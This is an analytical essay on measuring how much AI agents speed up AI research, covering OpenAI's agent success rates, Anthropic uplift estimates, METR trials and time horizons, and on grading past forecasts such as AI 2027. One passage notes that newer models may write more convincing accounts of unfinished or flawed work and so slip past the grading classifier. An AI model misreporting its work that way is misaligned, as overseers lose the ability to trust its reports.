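The two explanations also overlap, because a company's spending on running research agents is a growing input that also pays for AI assistance. An analyst could correctly attribute the resulting progress to either spending or AI. Naam notes that Imas and Garicano's analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

Catching up is harder to rule out as a cause of acceleration when the data come from a single company. A developer that is behind can progress quickly by adopting known methods, and Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public record. But the industry's best models do not improve faster when one company catches up. METR's estimate of a 1.4-fold acceleration for all developers should therefore be less affected by catching up than its estimate of 1.9-fold for Anthropic. If AI caused 80%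 of the acceleration in each case, it made progress about 1.3 times as fast for all developers and 1.7 times as fast for Anthropic.

Comparing teams could help show whether AI assistance or spending caused most of the acceleration. If AI assistance did, the teams doing work that agents handle well should have sped up most, even where budgets and staff grew slowly. If spending did, the teams with the fastest-growing budgets should have sped up most. Anthropic has data on headcount and self-reported uplift by team, but outsiders can use the results only if the company finds a form it is willing to publish.

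### How OpenAI measured its agents

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks its researchers worked on with coding agents from January to July. An AI agent classified the records of this work. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. It also left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

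These tasks are more realistic than METR's because someone wanted them done. The measurements are less controlled, since the human times are estimates and each task may be done only once. A task could also count as a success if a human intervened, and over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's November update reported how often agents completed tasks on their own.

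| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied more by type of work than across these task lengths. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. They succeeded at answering technical questions 72% of the time, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Their success rate was 29% for building environments for training and testing models, and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

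The agents contributed less to ideas. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later stages of training and on safety still credited people with every idea they named.

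OpenAI's researchers also increased their use of agents, from the equivalent of half an eight-hour workday per researcher per day in May to 5.7 workdays by October. At list prices, the median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August.

This growth in use did not produce a comparable jump in model capability. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is at most 17%, and OpenAI says its models score higher on the internal version than on Epoch's. However, agents did less total work than people until June 2026, so an average that starts in August 2025 would hardly reflect any recent acceleration. OpenAI also paused some of its training over the summer, which could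 hide part of the agents' effect.

### When researchers delegate different tasks

OpenAI warns that success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing software to run models. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the delegated work and writing this software makes up the rest, the overall success rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to half, the overall rate rises to 52% without the agents improving at either kind of task.

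There are signs of such a shift. In January, most of the agents' output went into research and infrastructure code. By August, use of the agents had grown for every kind of work, but OpenAI singled out technical help and monitoring, which had the highest success rates in its November figures. If these also made up a growing share of the two-to-four-hour tasks, they would have raised the success rate for that group.

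Delegation can also lower the measured success rate. As researchers come to trust agents, they may hand over harder tasks that they used to do themselves, and OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If the share of such tasks grows, the success rate could stay flat even as the agents improve.

OpenAI could remove much of this ambiguity by weighting each month's results as if the mix of work had stayed the same. That would correct for a shift from coding to monitoring, but not for researchers choosing easier coding tasks. A better test would give each new model the same random sample of tasks saved from March, with copies of the software and data as they were then.

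The choice of tasks to score could also distort the trend. If the outcomes of monitoring tasks are easier to establish than those of research proposals, the published rates give too little weight to work that requires judgement. TechRadar reports that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. The classifier may miss some of these, and it will miss more if newer models write more convincing accounts of what they did.

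### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

Naam used company data to test forecasts based on benchmarks. Google had published a chart like OpenAI's with its Gemini Argon model, though it covered only a single period. Naam put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If horizons double with every five ECI points, METR's trend implies horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours for such models, which are 33 and 41 times as long as Naam's figures.

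Naam raised OpenAI's figure because some requests are ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools malfunction. This adjustment favours the forecasters, and it matters most at high success rates. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

The conversion from ECI points to time horizons is less certain. GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, or 3.4 doublings if each doubling takes five points. If each takes seven, the difference is only 2.4 doublings, and the time horizon projected from GPT-5 would be half as long. The gap at OpenAI would still be about 16-fold.

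The choice of an 80% threshold affects Naam's conclusion about growth much more. OpenAI's two categories allow a rough check with METR's logistic formula if we assume that every task's length is the geometric midpoint of its category, about 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other.

| Implied horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
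| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four success rates therefore imply rapid growth in the 50% horizon and very slow growth in the 80% horizon. The agents' odds of success improved more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve. On a flatter curve, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are much shorter than those it completes 50% of the time. Naam is right that the 80% horizon has fallen further behind the projections, but the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's recent trend.

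The 80% horizon is also much more sensitive to small changes in the data, because it is far shorter than two hours, where these data start. If the October success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks were 48% instead of 46%, the implied 50% horizon would rise by 15%, to 2 hours 33 minutes, while the 80% horizon would rise by more than half, to 26 minutes. OpenAI's results on shorter tasks would give a more reliable estimate, but the caution about fitted slopes still applies.

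The hours are also hard to compare because they may refer to different people's working time. The professionals METR timed were slower than top engineers at AI companies would be, and Naam says an expert in a particular field could be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. If OpenAI's and Google's times refer to their own researchers, correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gaps to about three- and fourfold. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of seven or eight months. With a smaller correction, the delay would be longer.

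METR has also tested agents against people on a real research problem, comparing what each achieves for the same money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, and above which the person becomes cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes the first test, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% reduction in training time.

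Six models started from the March 2026 record, and each could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The highest would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour.

This result is a partial answer to Naam, because 22 hours is far longer than 16 minutes. The best agents could compete with people on a day or more of real research when the goal was clear and a program could measure progress. But agents fell behind as budgets grew, which supports Naam's view that research is harder to automate than benchmarks suggest. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and a single contest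 cannot represent all AI research.

AI can also speed up research a lot even if its 80% horizon is short. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI accelerates their research mainly by assisting them, not by contributing fully autonomously. A researcher can give an agent a three-hour task, spend ten minutes checking the result and still save time even if half the attempts fail. Naam's figures are stronger evidence against forecasts that agents will soon replace researchers than against METR's estimate that AI already helps them work faster.

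### Reported productivity and controlled trials

Anthropic employees' own estimates of their productivity gains from AI are much higher than METR's estimate of the company's acceleration. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average around 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that multiple.

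METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made 55% of the work that limits a company's progress 12 times as fast but did not shorten the rest, such as waiting for experiments, the company's overall pace would only double. In a May 2026 review of an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, METR (2026) also criticised the sample size, question framing and coarse answer options.

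Researchers can avoid relying on people's impressions by randomly assigning access to AI. In 2025 METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, as Simon Willison reports in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. But afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

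The tools in that trial are long out of date, so it provides little evidence of how much AI helps now, but it remains good evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees were wrong by the same factor, they would still be eight times as productive as they would be without AI. An error of that size therefore cannot explain the gap between their answers and METR's estimate for the company.

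Developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join METR's 2026 follow-up trial, so its estimated uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 is probably too low. This problem gets worse as the tools improve. If AI halves the time for some tasks, developers may withhold those tasks from the trial rather than risk having to do them without AI, and the trial then measures only the tasks on which AI helps less.

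Output is another possible measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. Kwa's result depends heavily on his assumption that a line of code is as useful now as it was before 2025. As a simple illustration, in a standard economic formula where coding has a weight of 40% and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies total output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. But if AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code increases only fourfold and output rises 1.7-fold.

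Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. Shares like this are hard to convert into a speed-up because AI changes which work a company does, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues. If agents run thousands of extra checks that nobody would have paid a person to do, their share of the work goes up, but research may be only slightly faster.

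To estimate the value of coding agents, OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best ones for three months. The median respondent would trade 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as a full team without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people without them. Under the square-root rule that the AI Futures Model uses for adding workers in parallel, that is equivalent to people working only 1.3 times as fast. These answers imply a much smaller benefit than those of Anthropic's staff, but they are also hypothetical.

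## Forecasts checked against outcomes

Staff surveys and logs of agents' work help forecasters estimate how fast AI is improving now, but they have to compare old forecasts with what happened to find out whether their methods can predict anything. Many forecasts about 2025 and some about 2026 have come due. Most of these concern benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenue, because few people expected AI to automate research so soon.

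### Ways to score a forecast

The outcome of a forecast can be hard to establish, even when the question is about a benchmark. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast several numbers for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. For RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine learning problems, the outcome was a Gemini 3 Pro score that covered only five of them. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, Epoch AI first used a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. An update in July had also changed most of OSWorld's tasks, so the forecasts and the outcome refer to somewhat different tests. One question, whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category.

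The simplest way to grade a forecast of a single number is to measure its error. A forecast of 88% for a score that ends at 81% is 7 percentage points too high. A ratio is more useful for quantities that grow exponentially, because a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is wrong by one doubling time, however large the quantity is. Graders use the Brier score for probabilities. They can also check ranges for calibration, since about 80% of a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome.

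The AI Futures Project grades its scenario with another measure, which it calls the pace of progress:

pace = predicted time for a rise / actual time for the same rise

If a forecaster expected a rise to take 8 months and it took 12, the pace is 8/12, or 0.67. If the rise is still under way, the grader looks up when the forecaster expected it to reach today's value. Pace puts dollars, test scores and working hours on one scale, and graders can use it to revise predicted dates. At a pace of 0.67, an event predicted for 20 months after the start would happen after 30. But a wrong starting value also changes the pace, even if the forecaster predicted the growth rate correctly.

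### METR's trend after March 2025

When METR published its trend in March 2025, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 24 February with a horizon of about 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, just under seven months, the trend implied a horizon of

60 minutes × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

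METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours, nearly four times as long as the old trend predicted. The old trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, 742 days after the start. It actually took 346 days, so progress was about 2.1 times as fast as the old trend.

The measurement is too rough to take that figure literally. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Even 5.3 hours is well above 191 minutes and would mean a pace of 1.4. But the starting point is uncertain too. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at the top of its interval, 106 minutes, the trend implied 5.6 hours. The old trend therefore fits only if METR's estimate was far too low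 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and far too high for Opus 4.6.

The date of the test also matters. GPT-5.2 held the previous record, which was about half as long as Opus 4.6's. The trend was behind by roughly one doubling the day before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and by two a day later.

METR had also changed its tasks by then, but it had measured three earlier models on the original suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes on that suite, and extending the trend from there gives the forecasts in this table.

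| Model | Release | Forecast from the trend | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 min | 94 min | 48–165 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 97 min | 138 min | 68–281 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 140 min | 289 min | 110–1,268 min |

All three models beat the forecast, although the forecast falls within each model's interval. The three results aren't independent, because the models attempted the same tasks. The change of task suite probably explains little of the gap for Opus 4.6, since it raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%.

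METR's 2025 paper also raised the possibility that growth had been faster since 2024. A doubling time of four months, the middle of the range it gave, implied about seven hours for February 2026. That was much closer to the measurement than the forecast from the long-term trend, which METR had emphasised and which was too slow in this test.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through X and its newsletter. About three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was much more confident of rapid progress than most AI researchers. The table shows how the group's forecasts turned out. The last column covers only the people who gave a valid 80% interval, who numbered between 111 and 149 depending on the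 question.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given or known at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
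| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but respondents clearly underestimated scores on Cybench and moderately overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because these would suggest dangerous hacking ability. They also expected companies to train hard for SWE-bench Verified because it featured in so many product launches. Epoch AI finds this second argument reasonable and is puzzled that SWE-bench Verified scores did not rise further.

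The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low, and those made afterwards were somewhat too high. The overall median fell between the two groups, close to the outcome.

The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' revenue at the end of that year was probably about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

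The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Three decisions by one company are a tiny sample, but the low forecast for weapons risk shows that respondents wrongly doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI points to a study in which superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake.

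Across the seven numerical questions, an average of 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than hundreds of intervals would normally provide, because the table contains only seven outcomes, however many people responded. The surprise in revenue, for example, affected everyone who answered that question.

Expert surveys provide a longer but patchier record. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays as well as people by 2026. ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. That forecast was too slow, as were the 2022 respondents' forecasts for tasks that ChatGPT soon completed.

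The best-known forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, are for 2030 and cannot be scored yet. Its experts predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours, up from 2%, and use 7% of the country's electricity, up from 1%. At a steady growth rate, the share of working hours would have to double about every 19 months to reach 18%, so annual measurements could show well before 2030 whether that forecast is on course.

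### AI 2027 at 65% or 75% of its pace

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that quantitative progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, coding is fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 32 months and happen in late 2027. The team thought slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it further, to mid-2028.

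The 65% figure depends on how the team averaged its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. A plain average of all 15 gave a pace of 75%, and their median was 84%. The team instead grouped related predictions and combined the groups, which gave 58% to 66%. It argued that computing power matters less than what companies achieve with it. That reason is sensible, but the choice of method can move the date for automated coding by almost a year, from about April 2028 at a pace of 58% to about May 2027 at 84%.

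OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas the scenario had predicted June. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%.

The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the team's model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the chart the team originally shared. The team says the chart contained an error, and it published both results. The lower grade is a fairer measure of what the team told the public, because the chart was the prediction readers saw at the time.

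Uplift, the speed-up of AI research due to AI, got a grade of only 17%. Second Thoughts initially took this to mean that uplift was 17% of the predicted level, and corrected its post after Kokotajlo and Lifland replied. The AI 2027 team had compared its new estimate of uplift with the scenario's path for uplift, which started too high. When the team wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed developers down. According to the AI Futures Project, uplift in late 2025 was about at the level the team had originally estimated for early 2025.

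A wrong starting estimate can lower a forecast's grade. Suppose a scenario has AI speeding up research by 10% at the start and 30% after ten months, but the actual speed-up is zero at the start and 14% after ten months. The scenario reached 14% after two months, so the pace is two months divided by ten, or 0.2. Yet the speed-up grew by 14 points, which is 70% of the predicted 20. The low grade correctly reflects how far reality is behind schedule, but it would be a mistake to assume that the speed-up will keep growing at a fifth of the predicted rate.

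The speedup from AI may since have come much closer to the scenario's forecast, which was that AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. In November, the team used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI had increased the company's overall pace of progress 1.7-fold. The two figures measure slightly different things, and METR's estimate has a wide range. If that estimate is roughly right, the actual speedup had nearly caught up within a year to what had been the scenario's least accurate numerical forecast about research.

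In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, summarized as 75%. It had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, on which progress had been slow. It also began to grade uplift separately for public and internal AI systems. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore reflects both faster progress and a change in what the team counted. Each grade covers the whole period since April 2025, so if the two were comparable, the rise would mean that progress between them ran at about 90% of the predicted pace.

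The scenario's descriptive predictions are harder to score. Agents that could book a trip but attracted few regular users appeared in mid-2025, as predicted, and coding agents became useful sooner than general assistants. The authors expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later judged the lead to be two months at most. They also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and found no sign of that. Some of the correct predictions were easy to make. For example, the authors admit that their passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published the scenario.

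Outside reviewers have mostly checked single predictions or given overall impressions. *Checking in on AI-2027* looked at the forecast that an AI system would score 65% on OSWorld in August 2025, and called it remarkably accurate because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September. But that score came from a revised version of the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored eight points higher on the revised version than on the earlier one, and OpenAI's Operator had scored seven points lower, so the change of test could have shifted the result by more than the forecast's three-point error. A man in Hamburg with no link to the forecast's authors runs the *AI 2027 Tracker*. AI agents collect evidence for it each week, and he must approve every change of status.

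FutureSearch's forecasters contributed to the research for AI 2027 but expected slower progress. A year later, FutureSearch found that many of AI 2027's specific predictions were close to reality. It also notes that the AI 2027 authors moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025 and moved back in early 2026. Their view of when AI would automate research was evidently not stable, even though many of their predictions about 2025 were accurate.

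### The five-year record of *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo published his earlier scenario in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it faced a harder test. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date could take the scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. This was his overall impression, and he did not count hits and misses. He gave it while introducing AI 2027, which he had helped Kokotajlo write.

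The scenario got the broad sequence right, from chatbots to systems that write notes to themselves and then to groups of models that work together. Where it was wrong about technical progress, it was often too slow. In the scenario, AI doesn't play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level until 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022. It also underestimated how well models would use their own notes in 2024. Kokotajlo overestimated AI's effects on society, and has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

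### Misses in both directions

*2025 in AI predictions* (2025), a collection of public claims and their outcomes, found that most forecasts about 2025 were too high. It warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect striking progress. The table lists some of those claims alongside forecasts that were too low or that their authors later considered too low.

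| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false | Too fast |
| Victor Taelin, 2024: his company HOC will have AGI by the end of 2025 | False | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei, 2025: AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | False by September in any useful sense | Too fast |
| Ryan Greenblatt, early 2025: an 8-hour horizon is plausible by about August | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
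| Jessica Taylor, 2023: word puzzles that people find easy will probably still defeat AI in 2025 | False | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025: revenue of $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year | About 12 hours by February | Probably too slow |

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, based his forecast on the expectation that AI companies would soon use far more reinforcement learning and complete much larger training runs. He thought this could produce a jump in performance on programming tasks whose solutions a program can check. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reports that both things happened but no very large jump followed, so he had overestimated their effect. An 8-hour horizon was only one outcome he considered plausible, so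 missing it is weaker evidence against him than missing his median forecast would be.

He then lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected horizons to double every 170 days. At that rate, GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's newer suite would grow to about seven and a half hours by February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval that includes his figure. So the horizon he had thought possible in August 2025 probably arrived about six months later, just after he lowered his expectations.

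Cotra's forecast failed sooner but less clearly. On 14 January 2026, her blog Planned Obsolescence published her forecast of the longest horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. Its 12-hour horizon was below her median, but by March Cotra thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and her new guess was over 100 hours. METR's existing task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it cannot settle the question.

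Her other forecasts allow a fairer comparison. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She scored these forecasts on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem in the year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. Among the harder tasks, AI had found proofs that might merit publication in a leading mathematics journal, though it perhaps could not write the paper. Nobody had reported an AI system organising a 100-guest wedding.

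Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four easier tasks and one harder task by December, and completing three easier tasks and perhaps one harder task by August is compatible with that. Her probabilities could therefore turn out to be well calibrated even if the successes came earlier in the year than she expected.

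### How much a good record proves

Short-term forecasts are most useful as evidence about AGI when people who disagree about AGI also make different short-term forecasts. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small difference could be due to chance. Someone can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think AGI is decades away because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what AGI requires. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who disagrees with Lifland mainly on this point.

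Suppose a reader considers an early and a late date for AGI equally likely. If the observed benchmark results had a 60% chance of occurring under the early date and a 50% chance under the late one, they should raise the reader's probability for the early date only from 50% to about 55%. Many more correct forecasts of the same kind would add little evidence. The same advance in training can raise scores on mathematics, coding and computer use together, so ten accurate benchmark forecasts may all follow from one correct belief about reinforcement learning.

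Records also differ in how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. The two records cannot be ranked, because it is easier to predict that most barriers will remain for another year than to predict which ones will be overcome. A forecaster who stated probabilities could get proper credit for bold predictions.

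Marcus's successes also include judgements that many people would dispute, such as his view that GPT-5 was underwhelming. Forecasters who grade themselves have room to be generous, though some are harsh, as the AI Futures Project arguably was about uplift. Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help score her tasks, and their answers differed on whether AI could already plan a child's birthday party. Graders can limit their own leeway by publishing their rules early. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists the conditions under which its grades would change. It is too early to grade the essay's best-known claim, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

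Selective memory is harder to correct. If 100 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right, and readers will later hear mostly about those three. *What 2026 looks like* is famous partly because it turned out well. Its detail makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, and Kokotajlo's challenge to produce a better scenario from 2021 is a reasonable reply to critics. But we can't tell from the scenario's success how well his method would work for other people, since few wrote comparable scenarios at the time.

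A forecaster can also be right about most parts of a model and wrong about its conclusion. According to Alexander's review of Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Cotra's forecasts for spending and the price of computing power were close, but she estimated algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was 200%. Over five years, her estimate gives a fourfold gain instead of a 240-fold one. The whole report would have looked accurate to someone who checked only the spending forecast.

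The practical effects of a given benchmark score have been just as hard to predict. By the end of 2025, the best RE-Bench score was above the human reference level, but AI companies still needed their researchers. Revenue grew faster than even AI Digest's optimistic respondents predicted, which does not fit the common view that AI's usefulness lags behind its impressive capabilities, as sceptics expect. Cotra, who came third among the 421 respondents, forecast only about $17 billion. This revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but it is far from showing that AI can replace the people who build it.
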